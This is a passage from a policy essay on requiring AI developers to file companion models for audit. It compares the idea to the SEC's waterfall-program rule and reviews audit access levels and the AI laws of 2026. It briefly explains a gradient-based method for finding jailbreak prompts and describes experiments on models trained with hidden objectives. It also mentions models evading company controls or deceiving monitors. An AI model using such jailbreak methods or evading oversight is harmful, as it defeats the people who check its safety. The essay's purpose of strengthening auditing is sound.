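Ryan Bubb, a law professor at New York University, made the most thorough case against the plan in a January 2015 report that Intex paid for. Intex sold software that investors used to model waterfalls, and the SEC had expected free programs to reduce sales of such products. Bubb disclosed the payment and said that the views were his own, and the report's arguments can be judged separately from its funding.

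Bubb argued that the SEC had misidentified the problem. The usual reason to force disclosure is that the seller knows something the buyer doesn't. Here, investors already had the information they needed, because the contract set out the payment rules and separate rules covered the data on the loans. The only open question was who should write the software, and Bubb saw no reason why the market would fail to settle it. Intex, Bloomberg, Trepp and Moody's Analytics already competed to supply it, Bloomberg had added tools written in Python, and specialists could do the work more cheaply than each issuer could on its own.

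Bubb also denied that better access to waterfall programs would have prevented the losses of the financial crisis. The banks that created mortgage bonds had such software and still held large amounts of them. By May 2008, Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion on mortgage-related assets and Merrill Lynch $37 billion. People had fed wrong assumptions into the models. In 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers calculated that a fall in house prices would cause losses of 17.1% on a pool of risky mortgages, but gave that scenario a probability of only 5%.

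This is strong evidence that a program alone would not have saved investors, but weaker evidence that the program would have been useless, since even a well-informed buyer needs a correct waterfall to turn assumptions into a price. Bubb's argument about missing information also does not address part of the SEC's case, which concerned the time, money and mistakes involved in turning text into code. Vendors reduce these burdens but charge for it, and their code is also a translation of the text. Vanguard wanted an authoritative version from the party that had written the contract.

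The same test has a different result for AI. Even the most skilled vendor cannot rebuild a closed model from its system card, because the card does not contain the weights or anything equivalent. Outsiders who study a closed model do lack information. Bubb's main objection to the waterfall program therefore does not apply to a companion model, but the demand that regulators first show what a filing would fix still applies.

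### Removal without a decision

The SEC never voted on the merits of the waterfall program. Cadwalader's *SEC Re-Proposes Shelf Eligibility Conditions for Asset-Backed Securities* reported that in 2011 the SEC separated the requirement from the rest of the package and said it intended to propose it again. It had not done so by August 2014, when it adopted most of the package. The final rules required issuers to publish standardized loan-level data for several asset types, but the SEC listed the program among the proposals it was not adopting "at this time" and described them as still outstanding.

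The law firm Cadwalader counted the waterfall program among the most controversial parts of the original plan. Its *At Long Last—SEC Adopts Final Regulation AB II* (2014) noted that at least one commissioner had spoken in favour of adopting most of the unfinished proposals later. That December, the securities industry association SIFMA sent the SEC a letter, *Regulation AB II Proposed Provisions Not Finalized* (2014), asking it to issue a new proposal before adopting any of those proposals, citing the time that had passed and the lack of clarity about what the program had to do. Intex met SEC staff about the program the following April.

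In September 2025, the SEC requested comment on its rules for asset-backed securities in a concept release, a document issued before any rule is drafted. The SEC (2025) asked 39 questions about mortgage data, borrowers' privacy and the legal definition of an asset-backed security. It did not ask about reviving the waterfall program, though supporters could raise it because the release invites comments on any other aspect of the rules.

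The 2025 release also shows that some filing rules can achieve little. The SEC had required up to 270 items of data on each mortgage behind a publicly registered bond. Government-linked agencies are exempt, but other issuers had registered no new mortgage bonds since June 2013, selling them privately to large institutions instead. Many in the industry blamed the data requirements, but those can't be the whole explanation, because registrations stopped more than a year before the SEC adopted them. The SEC mentioned other possible causes, including the agencies' dominance of the market.

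Whatever the cause, the market had become private, so a filing duty attached to public offerings produced no filings. In 2010, the SEC had also proposed extending its disclosure rules to private sales, but it left that out of the final rules, along with the waterfall program. A companion-model requirement triggered by public release would similarly miss any model that a developer used only internally, or offered to a few selected customers under terms that the law did not count as a release.

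### Exact rules and learned behaviour

The waterfall program resembles a companion model in that outsiders could run it on inputs they chose. But issuers could write out the payment rules exactly, and nobody can do that for the behaviour of a large neural network.

The arithmetic itself is not the difference. The min in the payment rules can be rewritten with the same max(0, …) step that neurons use:

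min(P, B) = P − max(0, P − B)

If P is 10 and B is 6, the formula gives 10 − 4 = 6. If P is 4 instead, it gives 4 − 0 = 4. A waterfall can therefore be written as a tiny neural network. Its parts are readable because a lawyer decided what each one was for, and the contract records that purpose.

The number of cases is also small enough for a tester to check each one. When the five classes in the example receive principal in order, there are six possible outcomes: the money runs out while the issuer is paying one of the five classes, or the issuer pays all five in full. In a network made of max(0, …) neurons, each neuron is either active or at zero for a given input, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these may never occur, but too many do for anyone to check them one by one, and frontier models are far larger.

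More importantly, an investor and an issuer whose programs divide the same $10 million differently can read the contract to find out which program is wrong. A deployed language model has no such contract. Its developer may publish a description of how the model should behave, but the weights alone determine what it does, and its behavior often departs from the description. If a companion model answers differently, it may be a poor copy, or the difference may be unavoidable because the companion is smaller, and no document can show which explanation is right.

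This also explains why two hours was at least an arguable estimate for a waterfall. The issuer was translating existing rules into code. The developer of a companion model has no text to translate and must train a second model, whose errors it can measure but not remove. An issuer could reasonably guarantee that its code followed the contract, but a developer could guarantee at most a measured score on stated inputs for a named version of the model.

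Some parts of an AI service do resemble payment rules. Developers write the system prompt themselves, along with ordinary code that blocks certain requests or sends them to a different model. They could file an exact copy of that code, with no fidelity gap, and outsiders could run it and hold the developer to it. But the copy would show only what happens to a request before it enters the network and after it leaves, and the faults that auditors most need a companion model to find are inside the network.

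## Publication, confidential deposit or direct access

Auditors can look for faults inside a network by studying either a companion model or the deployed model itself. A law could provide for such audits in several ways, which differ in who gets access and to which model.

| Option | Who gets access | What they can study |
|---|---|---|
| Published companion | Anyone | The whole companion, and the deployed model's answers |
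| Confidential companion | Approved auditors | The same, under a duty of confidentiality |
| Deployed model in escrow | An escrow agent, then auditors if an agreed condition occurs | Nothing at first, then the whole deployed model |
| Supervised white-box access | Approved auditors | The deployed model's internals, on computers that the developer or a regulator controls |

Escrow mainly preserves evidence. If a model causes serious harm and the developer has since replaced it, investigators can still examine the version that caused it. But nobody studies the deposited model until a condition in the agreement is met, so escrow does little to help find faults before they cause harm.

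### Why queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a model, because many of the best methods for finding faults use the model's internals. A finite number of queries can reveal a fault but cannot, without further assumptions, prove that the model has none.

One such method searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. Suppose an auditor wants to change one token in a 20-token prompt so that the model answers a harmful request. If the model knows 100,000 tokens, there are 2 million possible changes, and an auditor with black-box access has to run the model to test each one. White-box access lets the auditor calculate the gradient g, which shows how small changes to a token's vector affect the loss (here, how far the model is from giving the harmful answer). The effect of swapping one token for another is then roughly

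change in loss ≈ (new token's vector − old token's vector) · g

A single backward pass through the network gives g for all 20 positions. The auditor can then rank the 2 million changes with little computation and run the model on only the most promising few hundred. Casper and colleagues point out that many attacks on closed models use this method indirectly, by searching on an open model and trying the result on the closed one. An auditor with a companion model would have to work the same way.

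A model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to check that a chatbot doesn't flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. With query access alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. With white-box access, the auditor can train classifiers to predict from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal. If none succeeds, the model probably lacks the information it would need to adapt its answers this way. The same result from a companion model would be much weaker evidence, because a larger deployed model might pick up political hints that its companion misses.

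White-box access also lets auditors test the deployed model separately from its surrounding filters and fine-tune it to look for suppressed abilities, which a distilled companion may not have inherited.

An experiment led by Anthropic researchers gives some direct support for these arguments. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The experiment does not show how much the weights contributed, because there were so few teams and the successful ones also had the training data.

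### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Access to the model | Length | What the audit can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off | A few weeks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
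| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, including output probabilities and samples of logs | Months | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all the company's models | Several years | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | As AAL-3, plus inspection of training data and hardware | Continuous | Entirely new ways to cheat; compromised chip supplies | Several million dollars a year |

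"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. As of January 2026, it considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. METR's access at Anthropic since October suggests that some companies can grant outside access sooner than that, though the arrangement does not exactly match any of the four levels.

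A companion would not fill the gap at the two lower levels, where auditors do not get the deployed model's weights. Brundage and colleagues warn against what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws the wrong conclusion by treating a partial or simplified object as enough to judge the whole. Treating a companion as the deployed model would be such an error. At AAL-2, auditors are supposed to verify that the system they examine is the one customers use, which a companion by definition is not. An auditor who studied every weight of a companion but could only query the deployed model would therefore still be working at AAL-1.

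### Keeping direct access secure

The usual objection to white-box audits is that they could leak a developer's weights or methods. Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards. The developer can run the auditors' procedures through a special API without handing over the weights. Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts can require confidentiality, as in financial audits. With these measures, Casper and colleagues think auditors need not pose a greater risk of leaks than the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

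Such an API needs careful design because ordinary-looking results can reveal the weights. For example, if it returns the products y = W·x for a layer with 4,096 inputs, an auditor who knows the activations x can solve for every weight in W using 4,096 linearly independent activation vectors and their products. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure that lets developers challenge particular requests and have someone settle the dispute.

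The security technology has also had little testing at the scale of frontier models. Brundage and colleagues cite trials of a system called PySyft with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. PySyft used protected areas of Nvidia chips to keep each side's secrets from the other, but the trials covered only small, non-production systems.

### What a companion adds to direct access

A published companion would open research to far more people than any supervised arrangement would. Researchers would not need the developer's approval or a confidentiality agreement, and the developer would not know what they were looking for. A confidential companion would not widen participation, because it would go to the same few auditors who could otherwise study the deployed model.

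Publication also makes experiments easier to reproduce. Anyone can download the same file years later and repeat a test, whereas supervised access ends with the auditor's contract, and the developer may retire the model. But repeating a test on the companion confirms only a finding about the companion. Holding the deployed model in escrow would do more for reproducibility, since a second team could repeat the first team's tests on that model.

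Thieves would gain less from a stolen companion than from a stolen frontier model, which matters if auditors have to keep a copy on their own computers. Under supervised access they never hold a copy, so the security argument for a companion is weaker than it appears.

A companion is unlikely to save money either. Training a dense companion for a model like Grok 4 would cost an estimated $2.5 million to $24.5 million, which could pay for at least part of a year of auditing at AAL-3. Auditors would still have to study the companion once it was trained.

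A confidential companion could be more useful for letting auditors rehearse their tests. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors get complete access to a mock version of a model and its data, develop their tests on it, and submit the finished tests to run on the real model and data. Fidelity matters less here because the evidence comes from the deployed model. A poor mock version wastes the auditors' time but does not mislead them about the result. The mock version might not need to be a distilled copy, as long as its layers and software work the same way as the deployed model's.

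A regulator could extend this arrangement to the public. Any researcher could develop a test on a published companion, and an auditor with supervised access could run the most promising tests on the deployed model and publish the results. This would let many people contribute tests while still producing evidence about the deployed model. Someone would have to choose among the submissions, and the rules would have to prevent the developer from refusing a test because it expected embarrassing results.

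### Companions that auditors build themselves

Outsiders who have enough of a model's decisions can train their own readable surrogate, or mimic, which the developer cannot design to make itself look good.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, did this for COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They could not query COMPAS, but the news organization ProPublica had obtained scores and criminal records from a Florida county through a public records request. The researchers trained two models of the same readable type:

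prediction = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₙ(xₙ)

Here each x is a fact about the person, such as age, and each h is a curve showing how that fact raises or lowers the prediction. A fuller version also includes pairs of facts. The researchers trained one model to reproduce the COMPAS score and the other to predict who reoffended. Because both models add up their curves, the researchers could subtract one age curve from the other to see where COMPAS assigned more risk than the outcomes justified.

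The curves for prior offences largely agreed, but the race curves differed. The mimic assigned more risk to African Americans and less to white defendants than the outcomes supported. It also assigned too much risk to women and too little to people aged 18 and 19. Tan and colleagues caution that the recorded outcomes could reflect historical discrimination.

They tested the method on two scores whose workings were partly known. For a simple police score that added 3, 1 and 1 points for three circumstances, the mimic recovered those numbers exactly. For a Chicago police score, they trained the mimic on 16 facts, though the police said the score used only eight of them. The mimic gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex.

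The method finds differences but does not establish their cause. People aged 18 to 20 made up only 3% of the Florida data, so the curves for them are uncertain. COMPAS may also use facts that ProPublica did not have. Tan and colleagues devised a test for this. If a missing fact affects both the score and the outcome, the two models should tend to make their larger errors on the same people. They did, which suggests that the data lacked at least one important fact.

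In the clinical audit study mentioned earlier, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 prediction models for stroke patients and mixed them with eight clean models. Some flaws understated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others made the predicted risk jump at an arbitrary value. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could only submit patient data and read the predictions, and had no data on patients' actual outcomes.

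The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. All three failures came from the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. A program written by people who knew the three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws. Giving the auditor the weights of two clean neural networks barely improved its surrogates, which accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs with the weights and 94.7% without them.

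The main difficulty was false or trivial alarms. A program could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of these failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failures described something real but small, while 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not in the model. The auditor also reported problems in 21 of 24 runs on clean models.

This is evidence that outsiders don't need a model's internals, at least for small models. The stroke models had 25 inputs, and the auditor's instructions specified which kinds of problem to report. The planted groups contained 6% to 13% of patients, so the auditor did not have to search for anything as rare as a secret trigger phrase. An outside surrogate might well make a companion unnecessary for a lender's scoring model, but queries are much less likely to reveal a hidden fault in a chatbot.

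### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to explaining opaque models when the stakes are high. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and its users may not know which ones. She therefore proposes that nobody deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs as well. A milder version of her proposal would require developers of opaque models to report how accurate readable alternatives are.

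For data in tables, readable models often perform as well as opaque ones. Rudin cites a short list of rules using age, sex and prior offences that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Liu and Yang were not testing Rudin's claim, but their results fit it. They measured how often each model assigned a higher risk to a patient who died, or who had a bad outcome, than to one who did not. Their logistic regressions, the simplest models, got this right 79.4% of the time for both outcomes, compared with 78.9% and 79.1% for the neural networks.

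Rudin's argument is hard to apply to frontier models because nobody has a readable model that can write software or answer questions as well as they can. Even the lowest cost estimate for a sparse equivalent of Grok 4 was $49 billion. The argument can still apply to particular uses of a frontier model. A bank that asks a chatbot to approve loans could use a readable scoring model instead, and a regulator could require that without demanding anything from the chatbot's developer.

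Her reasoning also implies that a companion is least informative about the abilities that only the larger model has, which are the reason a company keeps that model. If a companion did everything the deployed model does, the developer could deploy the companion instead.

### The law in December 2026

None of the main AI safety laws in Europe or the United States requires a companion model. The European Union instead lets its regulator examine the deployed model.

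The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested the models and give the documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training content and give information about the model to businesses that build on it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

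If the documents are not enough to check compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks, it can demand access to the model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this can include the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can appoint independent experts, and it can order the provider to turn off any logging that would reveal what they are testing.

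These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Commission can therefore already legally obtain better evidence than a companion model could provide. But it investigates case by case, and the rules give independent researchers no access of their own.

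American states rely more on published documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model. A system card with the required information is enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act will require a similar report from 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that large developers must describe how far outside evaluators were involved, though this does not require them to involve any. The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

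Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier safety and state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The audit covers compliance and internal controls, so a developer might pass it without the auditor examining the model's internals.

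The Illinois penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a companion-model law copied them, paying the first fine might be cheaper for a developer than training even the smallest analog of a model like Grok 4.

Federal testing in the United States is formally voluntary. Enterprise DNA, an AI training company, reports that a June 2026 executive order lets developers give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted commercial partners. Anthropic also submits its systems for pre-deployment testing to the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asserts that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases using unspecified criteria. If so,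 developers may have little choice but to cooperate.

### What companies and outside groups proposed in 2026

Two leading developers and ARI published plans for federal law in 2026. All three plans would give government examiners or independent evaluators some access to the developers' actual models, and none includes a companion model.

Anthropic (2026) proposed that every large frontier developer regularly engage an independent evaluator, who would get access to its most capable models and unredacted risk reports, then publish a review of the developer's conclusions. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the top-rated ones at random. The plan also includes ways to block dangerous deployments. Evaluators would have to keep a model's architecture and size confidential, but the analog proposal would reveal the architecture and narrow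 down the size.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The proposal also calls for annual compliance audits and periodic technical assessments by certified outsiders.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) points out that the plan's effectiveness would depend on CAISI having enough staff and tools to keep up. The plan also relies on measurements that do not yet exist, such as a measure of loss of control. A companion model would solve neither problem, because auditors would have a second model to study and would still lack an agreed test.

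ARI would have the government itself examine every covered developer, with a permanent supervisory team like those the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks. Accredited private examiners could take over some of the work later, but the government would always do part of it.

Developers have a commercial reason to prefer confidential evaluation to publishing a model. That cannot explain ARI's choice, because ARI is an outside group and wants stricter supervision than OpenAI does. ARI may not have considered companion models.

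### Duties that begin with deployment

The deadline in the analog proposal runs from the date a laboratory deploys a frontier model, so the proposal would not cover models used only internally. SB 53 also defines deployment as making a model available to others, but it has a separate rule for internal use, and the 2026 plans cover internal models too.

| Law or proposal | At release | For internal use |
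|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Transparency report | Summaries of risk assessments sent to the state, normally every three months |
| RAISE Act | Transparency report | Safety framework must cover risks from internal use |
| Anthropic | System card | Risk report at least every six months, covering substantially riskier internal models |
| OpenAI | CAISI evaluation | Periodic assessments that include highly capable internal models |
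| ARI | Published test results | Same standards and examinations as for released models |

The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes the quarterly summaries, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's rule. Anthropic's position has shifted. Its earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* tied the system card to deployment and included no regular reports on internal models.

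Deployment has practical advantages as the trigger for the requirement. It is a public event with a date, so anyone can check whether a companion appeared on time, whereas internal use can begin gradually and outsiders may not know about it. Released models are also fewer and more stable than experimental versions, which keeps the cost down. A companion to an unreleased model would also show competitors what the developer was working on, so the developer would have a stronger trade-secret claim than for a product already on sale.

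But a model can do harm before any customer uses it. Thieves could steal its weights, or it could evade the company's controls. A company might also use it to speed up AI research, and its successors could then improve faster than outsiders realize. ARI argues that internal models can become dangerously capable before any public release, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations triggered by deployment may not give governments enough visibility.

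If developers must complete a new duty before launch, their staff will be under pressure to finish it quickly and may do it badly. The analog proposal's delay of one to three months eases that pressure. A duty triggered by release also makes release more burdensome, which gives a developer another reason to keep its best model internal.

The obvious alternative is a fixed schedule. For example, a rule could require developers to provide a companion every three months to the most capable model they were using, whether or not they had released it. Staff would not have to rush before each launch, and developers could no longer avoid the duty by withholding a model. But a model that went into use the day after a deadline could run for almost three months without a companion. During that time, regulators would have to rely on what they knew about its predecessor, which is reasonable only if successive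 models improve gradually.

A quarterly schedule would work better for confidential companions than for published ones, because a developer would have good reason to resist publishing copies of an unreleased model. Even a confidential companion would take time to train and test, and the company might have changed the internal model by then. Supervised access would avoid that delay, since auditors could start on the day the company began using the model.
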